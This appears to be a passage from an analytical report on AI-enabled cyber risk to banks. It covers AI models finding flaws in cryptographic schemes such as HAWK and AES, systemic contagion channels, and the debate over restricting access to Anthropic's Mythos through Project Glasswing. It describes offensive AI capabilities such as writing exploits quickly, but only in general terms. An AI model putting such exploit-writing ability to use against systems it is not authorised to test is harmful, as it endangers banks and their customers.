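The bank summarised the papers fairly when it wrote that the time frame might be shorter than previously believed but that the risk was not yet imminent. A lower hardware requirement does not establish a date. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said on 30 September that quantum computing could be widely available by 2030, according to Jornal Económico's *BCE adverte que o risco quântico para a criptografia é uma realidade* (2026). That would be about a year after the end of the period the bank gave for AI.

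### AI finds flaws in the mathematics

In the spring, Claude Mythos found programming errors in cryptographic libraries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves.

The more serious result was a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK uses and used it to develop the attack. This took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

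For a small version called HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to reach its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). No bank had to change anything, because HAWK was still experimental, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) points out.

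The other result was an attack on a weakened form of AES. The full cipher scrambles data in 10 rounds, and Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack is still impractical, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 chosen messages. Mythos found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

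HAWK is the more important case for the bank's comparison because it was meant to be safe even from quantum computers, and the attack that weakened it works on ordinary ones.

### The December disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses independently while testing models that were not yet released. These are flaws in the mathematics rather than programming errors, so they have existed for as long as the methods have.

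The companies did not name the affected algorithms. After consulting the US government, they also withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the early reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum". British officials confirmed that the discovery affected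 cryptography in use but saw "no immediate threat".

Outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are because the companies have not disclosed how effective their attacks are. An attack that makes a key a thousand times easier to recover may still be too slow to be practical. But two competing companies made such discoveries separately and two governments have acknowledged a problem, which is better evidence than the bank had for Mythos in May.

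Disruption of current cryptography now belongs in the AI column of the Bank of Spain's figure as well as the quantum column. The Bank of Spain gave the AI column a high probability and a time frame of one to three years. Its estimate for quantum computers may still be right, since nobody has built one that can break these keys. But a bank that used that estimate to decide when to replace its cryptography would have allowed itself too much time.

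AI may also bring the quantum threat closer. Babbush and colleagues noted that researchers are using AI to find better error-correcting codes, which could reduce the number of qubits an attack requires.

### Replacing a bank's cryptography

In Box 5.3, the bank recommended a clear understanding of "cryptographic inventories", sound governance and close contact with service providers. A cryptographic inventory lists where an organisation uses cryptography, which algorithms and keys it uses, and for what purpose. The bank also said that moving to post-quantum cryptography would require advance planning and a lot of technical and organisational work, but it set no date for the move.

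This advice has become more useful since May. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms are weak, and if somebody named them, a bank without an inventory would first have to search its systems for them. Much of the cryptography is inside products the bank buys, and only the supplier can change it. Both ends of a payment connection must also support the new method before either can stop using the old one.

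Data that must stay secret for a long time should move to new encryption first. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a bank needs five years to complete its move, and each customer record must stay confidential for ten. If somebody can break the old encryption in year eight, records created and intercepted today will be readable for the last two years of that period, and those created and intercepted just before the move is finished will be readable for seven. Delaying the move would expose more records, and the bank cannot later protect copies that an attacker already has.

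Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Banks will find it hard to match that date because they have more old equipment and depend on more outside parties. Post-quantum methods also need considerably more computing resources than elliptic curves, which may be a problem for small devices.

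The new standards might also have flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack is separate from the weaknesses disclosed in December. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The new method would matter more if designers enlarged a part of the standards that they keep at a fixed size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the work does not break this kind of cryptography.

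CIRG expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that allow a single scheme to be replaced quickly. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls this ability to switch the real measure of readiness. The Bank of Spain did not mention it in Box 5.3 and wrote of "a future transition" as if there would be only one, but after the attack on HAWK, banks should expect to replace their algorithms more than once.

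### The agreement with Portugal

The Bank of Spain took up the subject again in October, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with Portugal's central bank during a two-day meeting in Lisbon. Alves (2026), in *Banco de Portugal e Banco de Espanha lançam cooperação*, described the plan on 23 October. The two central banks may carry it out in three phases:

1. They share information, good practice and methods.
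2. They study which dependencies their financial sectors have in common, how prepared firms are and what should move first.
3. They run tests, check that systems still work together and assess new technologies.

They may also set up a working group with the industry for the second and third phases. Their reasoning resembles the Bank of Spain's argument about shared software. Banks in both countries use some of the same suppliers and market infrastructure and must be able to exchange data, so an uncoordinated move could itself create systemic risks. At the same meeting, the central banks presented the programme to executives from some of the two countries' largest financial institutions.

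The headline of the Spanish announcement (Banco de España, 2026) refers to a migration to "quantum cryptography", which uses quantum physics to transmit information securely. Post-quantum cryptography is a different technology that runs on ordinary computers, so banks can introduce it without quantum equipment.

The agreement is an early step, and as a memorandum between two central banks, it does not require Santander or a Portuguese lender to replace anything. Studying shared dependencies is still the right place to start, and it is equally useful if the next break comes from AI.

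The Bank of Spain mentioned the cooperation again on 3 December, when it published its next Financial Stability Report. *Spain, Portugal eye quantum-proof encryption to protect payments* (Aguado, 2026) reports that the bank warned that a quantum-related disruption at a critical provider could interrupt payments and "undermine confidence". The bank wanted central banks to use their regulatory and supervisory powers against such risks. The American warnings have also sped up the Spanish government's plan to renew the digital security of public administrations, according to *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (El Plural, 2026).

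## How cyber attacks could become a financial crisis

Faster exploits and weaker cryptography endanger every bank that relies on the flawed technology. The Bank of Spain thought trouble at those banks could add up to a financial crisis, because banks share technology and because missed payments and lost confidence can spread to banks that nobody has attacked.

### Incidents, outages and systemic events

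The Banco de España considers an isolated cyber incident unlikely to matter much for financial stability. If criminals locked the computers of one medium-sized bank for two days, its customers could not pay their bills and the bank would lose money, but other banks would carry on as usual.

Now suppose the criminals attack a company that sends payments on behalf of 60 banks. All 60 lose the service at the same time, even though nobody has broken into any of them. The harm may still be small if the company recovers quickly or the banks have another way to pay.

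A systemic cyber event stops the financial system from doing its work. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England paper (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), describes that work as making and settling payments, moving money from savers to borrowers, and insuring against or spreading risk. The Banco de España thought such an event would require simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on several banks or a provider they share. The attacks would have to undermine confidence in so many institutions or financial instruments that the whole system suffers.

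If the attacks hit one bank at a time, customers of the affected bank could use another bank. A mild attack might take down a bank's website without stopping its payments. Most payments can be delayed for an afternoon, but two weeks would be too long for wages.

The Bank of Spain did not put numbers on any of these conditions, but the Bank of England has for one of them. According to Adeney and colleagues, its Financial Policy Committee expects the system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even under severe stress, so an outage that lasts overnight is too long.

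### Ten banks and one product

Shared technology can make a crisis more likely without making the average bank less safe. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance per year of being disabled by an attack. In one case, the risks are independent. In the other, all ten banks run the same product, and an attack disables them only if it exploits a flaw in that product.

| In a given year | Independent risks | One shared product |
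|---|---|---|
| Expected number of disabled banks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that no bank is disabled | 82% | 98% |
| Chance that at least three are disabled | 0.09% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are disabled | About 1 in 98 quadrillion | 2% |

The expected number of bank failures is 0.2 a year (ten times 2%) in both cases. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If the risk comes from the shared product, the chance is 2%, because all ten fail whenever the product does. If half of each bank's risk came from the shared product and half from its own weaknesses, all ten would fail together in about 1% of years.

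A good record is weak evidence of safety in the second world. The ten banks have about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 years without a single failure, so their supervisors could easily conclude that the product was sound.

The example also shows why the speed of AI matters. If AI doubles each bank's risk to 4%, the independent banks fail twice as often, but the chance of losing all ten is still negligible. If the banks share a product, that chance doubles to 4%.

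Sharing a provider can still be the right choice for each bank, because a specialised provider can afford better security than most of its customers. If sharing halves each bank's risk of failure from 2% to 1%, the expected number of failures among ten banks falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from almost zero to 1%.

Real banks fall somewhere between the two cases and differ in size. In Spain, the three largest banks account for about 72% of the sector, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, the Funcas paper by the economist Francisco Rodríguez Fernández. An attack there could therefore become systemic without disabling ten banks.

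### What banks have in common

Banks share operating systems, browsers, programming frameworks and payment networks, and they increasingly rent computing power from the same companies. Rodríguez Fernández reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about 63% of what businesses worldwide spend on cloud services. Banks also share AI suppliers. In the UK, the top three providers supplied 44% of the AI models that financial firms bought from outside in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

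A bank could in principle keep a second technology provider in reserve. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies American banks that depended on one technology company, and the paper's 2023 version explains why they had no second provider. Providers sell expensive bundles of services that don't work with each other's systems, and switching takes a long time. Because customers seldom leave, providers have less reason to compete on security. Each bank is also tempted to leave it to others to check on the provider.

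Criminals have already exploited a shared product on a large scale. In May and June 2023 they used a zero-day vulnerability in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to attack more than 2,500 organisations, including many financial ones. They stole data on 66 million people. The attacks were nearly simultaneous, but they did not stop anyone's payments.

Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience* reports that an international review in November 2025 advised the Spanish authorities to assess how much the financial sector relies on the same few outside providers.

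### Interrupted payments

Banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €100 million and a cyber attack prevents Bank A from paying. Bank B has €150 million from other sources but owes Bank C €200 million. It is now €50 million short, even though its own computers still work. If Bank B cannot borrow the money or use savings, Bank C will be short too.

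Kotidis and Schreft traced this process in a real attack that lasted several days. It hit a company that connected more than 50 banks and other institutions to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. When the company discovered the intruders, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, so its customers lost their usual way of paying. The researchers had confidential records of individual payments and a list of the company's customers, but could not name the company or give the date of the attack.

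In the 2023 version, Kotidis and Schreft compared the affected banks with unaffected ones, before and during the attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that would have affected both groups anyway. On the first day, the attack reduced the number of payments by 33% and their value by 46%.

The largest American banks were not customers of the company, so the affected banks normally sent only 0.7% of the money that moved through Fedwire. The attack disrupted about 0.32% of all Fedwire payments by value on the first day, and would have disrupted the full 0.7% if the banks had had no backup methods.

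The backups were simple but slow. Staff who had been authorised in advance could enter payments on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, usually with no more than three payments per call. On a normal day 93% of these banks sent at least one payment, but on the first day of the attack only 74% did. Later that day the banks gave priority to larger payments, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening.

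The trouble reached banks that had never used the company. On the first day, a bank's incoming payments fell by about 0.7% for each additional percentage point of them that normally came from the affected group. Small banks that were short of money became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, while many larger ones borrowed in the market and the very largest drew on their reserves. These banks sent more payments in the evening and so mostly avoided passing the shortage on.

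This is strong evidence both that payment problems spread and that inexpensive backups can contain an attack of this size. However, the banks that stopped the spread had working computers and plenty of places to borrow.

Larger attacks have only been simulated. Skinner (2020) cites a simulation from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which an attack on one of the most active American banks affected 38% of the payment network on average. If other banks responded by hoarding money, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. An attack on a group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could also impair a significant part of the system.

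The 38% is a share of the network that runs into difficulty, while the 0.32% in the real attack is a share of payments, so the two are not directly comparable. The difference also reflects the researchers' assumptions. Kotidis and Schreft point out that such results depend on guesses about how banks behave, and that the simulations leave out the backup plans that worked in the real attack.

### Deposit withdrawals

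Customers who hear that criminals have broken into their bank cannot easily tell how bad the damage is, and they can move their money elsewhere with little trouble. The bank has to meet the withdrawals from its cash, by borrowing, or by selling assets. If it has to sell quickly at low prices, it makes a loss, which gives the remaining customers more reason to leave. Customers of other banks with the same supplier may then wonder whether their own bank is next.

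The Bank of Spain's evidence for this channel comes from *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas. In a 2021 version, they identified 16 successful attacks between 2005 and 2017 on American banks with up to $10 billion in assets. They compared the branches of each attacked bank with branches of similar-sized banks in the same county, from three years before the attack to three years after.

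Deposit growth at the attacked banks' branches fell by 20 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Breaches caused by banks' own errors had no such effect, so customers seem to have been reacting to the banks' weakness against outsiders. The reaction was stronger among depositors who probably knew less about cyber risk.

A fall in growth over several years is much slower than a bank run. The Bank of Spain described the finding as an association with deposit "outflows", somewhat stronger than what the 2021 version measured. A newer conference paper, *Ruffle Feathers* (2026), reports significant outflows from the branches of attacked banks, using American data from 2010 to 2023.

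Both studies found that the money went to other banks nearby. In the Gogolin study, it went to large banks. The published version of *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets* also found no fall in deposit growth when the attacked bank was large. Depositors apparently trust large banks to have the resources to protect them.

These findings are reassuring for the banking system as a whole. If €1 billion moves from a savings bank to Santander, the money is still in the Spanish banking sector. The risk is greater if several large banks are in trouble at once, because customers then have no obviously safer bank and may prefer cash or government bonds. The studies cannot show how people would behave then. The 16 attacks also involved stolen customer data, and customers who cannot access their money for a week may react differently from those whose addresses have leaked.

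### Dearer funding and higher security spending

Banks may have to pay more to keep their depositors after an attack. Gogolin and colleagues found that the attacked banks raised their deposit rates. A bank with €20 billion in deposits would pay an extra €50 million a year if it raised the rate on all of them by a quarter of a percentage point.

The attacked banks also made riskier mortgage loans. They received as many applications as before, but from riskier borrowers, and they lowered their standards to keep approving the same share.

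Security spending is also a recurring cost that reduces profits. Gogolin and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that American banks spent over 10% of their technology budgets on security, about $2,300 per employee. Much of this cost is fixed regardless of a bank's size, so an arms race with attackers using AI would burden small banks most.

The Bank of Spain thought that lower profits would leave banks less able to withstand other shocks. This is reasonable, since banks absorb losses out of profits first, but the process takes years, which gives supervisors time to respond. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, found that during the banking turmoil of 2023, the shares of banks that had previously suffered cyber attacks did better than those of other banks. The attacked banks had fewer of the weaknesses that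 made the turmoil worse, which the researchers attribute to stricter supervision. An attack may therefore make a bank safer, at least when only a few banks need the extra supervision.

### Losses on loans to attacked companies

A bank can lose money when its customers are attacked. If an attack stops a factory, the company loses sales while still paying wages and rent. It may draw on a credit line, which is a loan the bank has agreed to provide on demand. If the company never recovers, the bank loses more than it would have before the attack, because the company owes it more.

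Companies did use this kind of help after NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Kotidis and Schreft cite research showing that bank credit lines and delayed payments to suppliers reduced the damage. NotPetya did not directly affect financial firms, so banks could lend. In the Bank of Spain's scenario, banks might be under attack too.

The Bank of Spain cited two studies on how cyber risk affects companies. *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun, 2023) measured each company's exposure by counting terms related to cyber security in the transcripts of 348,393 earnings calls. On these calls, managers of listed companies present their results and answer analysts' questions.

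Companies with more exposure had lower cash flow, return on assets and market value. A company that mentioned cyber risk had 34% higher odds of an attack in the following quarter than one that did not, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had kept only the terms that predicted attacks. Exposure at some companies also affected others in the same country and industry that had not mentioned cyber risk, which suggests that investors see it as a common problem.

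The researchers' estimate of the worldwide cost rose from $226 billion a year in the 2023 version to around $1 trillion in the newest abstract, which Marginal Revolution's July blog post *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026) quotes. The researchers call these back-of-the-envelope figures, and an estimate that more than quadrupled between versions is too uncertain for calculating how much banks might lose.

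*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies lose and rebuild their reputations. Share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around a data breach. Companies then improved their security and gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. Some raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker when the breach had exposed employees' records.

A company that loses 1.5% of its market value can normally still repay its bank. Neither study measured loan defaults, and both rely heavily on large listed companies, which are better able to survive an attack than a small supplier with one factory. Severe loan losses would require many more attacks, or far more destructive ones, than these studies observed.

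### The CrowdStrike outage

All the studies the Bank of Spain cited for these channels examine past attacks of limited scale, none of which disabled several large banks for days. In each case, healthy parts of the financial system absorbed the shock, since banks that were not attacked could borrow and worried depositors could move their money elsewhere. The studies therefore cannot show what happens when those parts fail too, or how the channels interact.

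The outage of 19 July 2024 is a better test of what happens when shared software fails in many places at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft Windows devices around the world. The company had roughly 24,000 customers, including about 60% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairing the computers took days.

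The CrowdStrike outage cost the banking sector an estimated $1.15 billion, according to TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024). Delta Air Lines reported a loss of about $500 million. No bank run or payment crisis followed. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's review, *CrowdStrike outage*, found minimal harm to consumers. Firms that had already identified their most important services, and what those services depended on, could restore them first. Some financial firms also provided services to others, which made the disruption worse.

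The outage suggests that shared software alone is not enough to cause a crisis. It was simultaneous, and severe for some organisations, but banks restored their important services before people lost confidence in them. This outcome is consistent with the Bank of Spain's conditions, which also require the disruption to be prolonged.

An attacker could make the same kind of failure much worse. CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover and quickly told them what had gone wrong. An attacker could hide the cause, corrupt records as well as stop computers, and strike again once the banks had recovered. They could also choose the worst moment, such as a day when many payments are due.

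Before restarting its machines, a bank that suspects an intruder has to find out whether the intruder is still there and whether its account balances are correct. In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, the company spent days checking its systems for malware before it reconnected most of its customers.

The CrowdStrike outage therefore shows that the financial system can cope with a brief, accidental failure of widely used software, but it is much weaker evidence that the system could cope with a week-long deliberate attack.

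### The Funcas scenarios

A month after the Bank of Spain's report, Rodríguez Fernández's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* set out four scenarios for what a crisis involving AI might look like, with numbers taken from past events.

| Scenario | Main past events used | Assumed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI-driven attack on a global bank and three of its suppliers | CrowdStrike outage; 2023 ransomware attack on the Chinese bank ICBC | $1 billion to $2 billion or more in direct losses; several days of disruption |
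| B. Deposit run spread by AI-generated fakes | Failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 | 25% to 40% of deposits leave in 12 hours |
| C. Trading programs sell together after false news | US "flash crash" of May 2010; market fall of August 2024 | Share indices fall by 10% to 12% in a day |
| D. Outage at a major AI or cloud provider | CrowdStrike outage | Several global banks disrupted at the same time |

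Scenario A is closest to Box 5.3. It assumes the attack disables 8.5 million devices, as in the CrowdStrike outage, and interrupts services for 8 to 24 hours. At the same time, a second attack disrupts the settlement of more than $9 billion in US government securities, the amount affected in the ICBC case. The losses approach $2.2 billion, the International Monetary Fund's estimate of a financial firm's worst cyber loss in a decade. A global bank could probably absorb that loss, so if the scenario became systemic, the cause would be the interrupted payments and loss of confidence.

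In Scenario B, the target is an imaginary regional bank with about $200 billion in assets and about 60% of its deposits uninsured. Attackers spread a fake video of panicking executives, along with invented news articles and social media posts, without having to break into the bank.

The assumed outflow seems high. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and customers asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. But about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and its customers were reacting to real losses at the bank. If the imaginary bank's uninsured depositors withdrew money at the same rate as Silicon Valley Bank's did on the first day, and the insured ones stayed, it would lose about 17% of its deposits.

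Rodríguez Fernández chose a higher figure because digital banking has developed since 2023, AI can spread rumours more widely, and depositors remember Silicon Valley Bank. The evidence on digital banking is weaker than this suggests, at least in Europe. In an ECB working paper, Jacoubian (2025) found that greater use of online banking only slightly increased extreme deposit outflows at large euro-area banks.

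Scenario C is mainly about how AI systems trade, and the attacker might do no more than invent the news. Scenario D could begin with an accident. Both describe real risks from shared technology, but neither tests the Bank of Spain's claim that AI will make software flaws easier to exploit.

Rodríguez Fernández also describes how an attack could grow into a crisis in five stages. An attacker finds a flaw, banks' systems fail, banks miss payments to each other, depositors lose confidence, and finally many institutions sell assets at once. He illustrates each stage with figures from past events, but the events are unrelated to each other. For example, the Firefox flaws that Mythos found did not cause the ICBC attack, and neither had anything to do with the flash crash.

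No past event has gone through all five stages, so the figures cannot show how likely an attack is to get from one stage to the next. Even if attacks had a 50% chance of making each of the four transitions, only one in 16 would reach the last stage. Banks can use the scenarios in planning, to check whether they would survive them, but the scenarios do not provide the probability estimate missing from Box 5.3.

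### Backups, varied systems and central bank money

Backups can help stop such a chain. In the Fedwire case they were cheap and more than halved the disruption, but the affected banks sent less than 1% of the money in the system. Ten banks send 60% of Fedwire payments, and if several of them had to telephone in their payments three at a time, they would not be able to clear the queue.

Backups are also less useful when a bank does not know which records it can trust. If it restores its systems from a copy the attacker has already altered, it may send out thousands of wrong payments. Adeney and colleagues note that trying to finish payments on the day they are due might sometimes do more damage than missing the deadline.

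Another defence is to use different systems. The CrowdStrike update crashed only Windows computers, and the FCA reports that some firms have since considered buying devices with other operating systems. Suppose five of the ten banks in the example use one product and five use another, and each product has an independent 2% chance of failure. The chance of losing all ten banks falls from 2% to 0.04%, while the chance of losing exactly five rises from zero to about 4%. This is probably an improvement if the other five banks can take over some of the work.

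AI could weaken this defence. The calculation assumes that the two products fail independently. That was fairly realistic until recently, because an attacker who had spent months learning to break one operating system had to start again with the next. But Mythos found flaws in several operating systems and browsers within weeks. An attacker with a similar model could prepare exploits for both products and use them on the same day. Different products may also contain the same library, so a bank that buys from two suppliers can still have the same flaw in both products.

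The best argument against the deposit and payment channels is that central banks can lend to banks that run short of money. A solvent bank with good collateral therefore need not fail just because customers withdraw their money or another bank pays late. *Cybersecurity and Bank Distance-to-Default* (Heo, 2025) found that cyber risk raises a bank's probability of default, but less so when the bank has ample liquid assets.

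In the Fedwire case, however, the attacked banks had enough money. Their reserves at the Federal Reserve rose by 16% relative to other banks' reserves, because they kept receiving payments but could not send enough out. Lending helped the banks that were waiting for payment, but it could not have helped the ones whose connection was down. A bank must also set up its access to central bank loans and pledge collateral in advance. If an attack disables the systems it uses for this, the bank may be unable to borrow when it needs to.

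## Access to defensive models and international coordination

Backups and central bank loans limit the damage from a successful attack. The Bank of Spain also wanted banks to find the flaws in their own software before attackers did. But when it published its report in May 2026, European banks could not use the most capable model for finding such flaws.

### What the bank asked for

Box 5.3 contains four requests:

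1. Firms outside the United States should have access to Project Glasswing "or similar initiatives", and the public and private sectors should exchange information regularly.
2. Where a technology could threaten the whole financial system, there should be global mechanisms for analysing it, testing it and sharing the findings, so that some countries and firms do not know much more than others.
3. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could be one of the forums for coordination.
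4. Europe should develop strong capabilities of its own in these technologies and in cyber defence, and should help to design the global solutions.

A bank with access to the model can run it on its own systems, while a bank that only receives findings learns what other people's tests found, and those tests may not have covered the programs it depends on.

The Bank of Spain did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos to the public. It also did not specify who should choose the firms, what security they would need or who should pay.

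In Reuters' account, Aguado called Glasswing a protective model, which made the request sound safer than it was. Glasswing is a programme whose members use Mythos, which can write exploits as well as find flaws, and there is no separate protective model. The work is defensive only because of who does it and on which systems. The request was controversial because a bank that joined would get a tool that could also be used to break into other banks.

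### Who had access in the spring

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), lists 11 partners. They are the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware companies Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the members up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

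JPMorganChase was the only bank on the list. But Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start, according to a source quoted in techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts in April that his bank had access too. Rodríguez Fernández reports in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of several large US banks within a day of the announcement.

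For a few weeks, European banks seemed likely to follow soon. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive on the plan. Ten days later, Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that banks elsewhere in Europe might get access within days or weeks, after security checks.

The US government then intervened because it feared that the model's abilities could fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely overseas, according to Payment Expert (2026). On 19 May, the publication understood that Glasswing still had no European-based members. Rodríguez Fernández also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. The Bank of Spain was therefore right to describe the members as American, but it did not mention that the US government was part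 of the obstacle to wider access.

On 2 June, 19 days after the bank's report, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members of the programme in more than 15 countries. Each new member had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

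Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to CP24 (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that they came from countries including Spain, Italy, India and Australia. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the newspaper also reported that they included NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. Spain's inclusion does not show that a Spanish bank gained access. The industries Anthropic mentioned were power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

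### The argument for access

The Bank of Spain argues that firms that use a model like Mythos early can repair their flaws before attackers have anything similar, while flaws at firms without it remain. Because banks and their suppliers are connected, in its view, attackers who break into the less prepared firms can then harm the rest, including Glasswing's members.

The head start was real, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show, but it lasted less than five months, until anybody could download GLM-5.3.

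A bank also gains less from a head start than a software maker does, because it runs so much software that it did not write. Suppose a bank's systems contain 100 serious flaws that a model like Mythos could find:

| Where the flaws are | Number | Who can repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Products from suppliers in Glasswing | 70 | The supplier, without the bank having access |
| Programs the bank wrote itself | 20 | The bank, if it can find them |
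| Products from suppliers outside Glasswing | 10 | The supplier, if it or a customer can find them |

The bank would be safe from the 70 flaws once Microsoft and the other suppliers had released patches and the bank had installed them. Access to a model would help the bank most with the 20 flaws in its own programs, which nobody else is likely to look for. The bank could also search the products it buys, report any flaws it finds and shield the affected systems while the supplier writes a patch.

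Firms without access to defensive models still benefit when others repair vulnerabilities, so they do not necessarily stay exposed to all of them. However, every published patch gives attackers a hint about the flaw it fixes, and a bank that is slow to install patches may be worse off for a while.

One firm's weakness does not always reach everyone, because how far the trouble spreads depends on how large the firm is and how many others rely on it. In the attack on the Fedwire service provider, banks that had never used the company received less money, but most of them coped. A flaw in a program that processes card payments for 40 banks is a problem for the financial system, while one in a program that only a small savings bank uses is a problem for that bank's customers.

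The argument is therefore much stronger for giving access to large banks and shared suppliers than for giving it to every firm outside the United States. Anthropic followed similar logic when it chose members in June, though it did not single out banks.

### The argument for restriction

Each new member makes a leak of access more likely. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, some misuse is practically certain even if the vetting is good.

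Members use Mythos on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so a thief who steals a member's password gets access to the model but not a copy of it. Anthropic can limit the damage by watching for suspicious requests and closing the account. The thief could still do harm before then, since Mythos needed only hours to write some of its exploits.

Restricting access to Mythos also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. In April, keeping Mythos from a careless bank kept a rare ability away from criminals. Since August, criminals have been able to download GLM-5.3, and since November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as capable as Mythos 5. Refusing a Spanish bank access to Mythos does not stop criminals from using either model.

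A second objection to wider access is that Anthropic can share what the model finds without sharing the model. It had done this from the beginning by reporting flaws to software makers, whose patches protect all their users. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would also run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The customer receives the results but cannot instruct the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that a human must approve any fix before the customer deploys it.

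This is nearly as good as access for the 20 flaws in the bank's own programs. It helps less with bought software, because Claude Security scans code that the customer owns. It also cannot replace a test of a live network, where two sound programs may be connected in a way that creates a weakness. The bank must let an American company's service read its code, and the resulting list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. Sharing the findings also risks a leak, especially if many authorities and banks receive the same list.

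Some doubts about access concern its usefulness more than its danger. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Finding more flaws may not help a bank that already has more patches than it can install.

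A bank with access to a defensive model could check which flaws are dangerous on its own systems and repair those first, rather than rely on Microsoft's ratings, which proved a poor guide in the Windows patch experiment.

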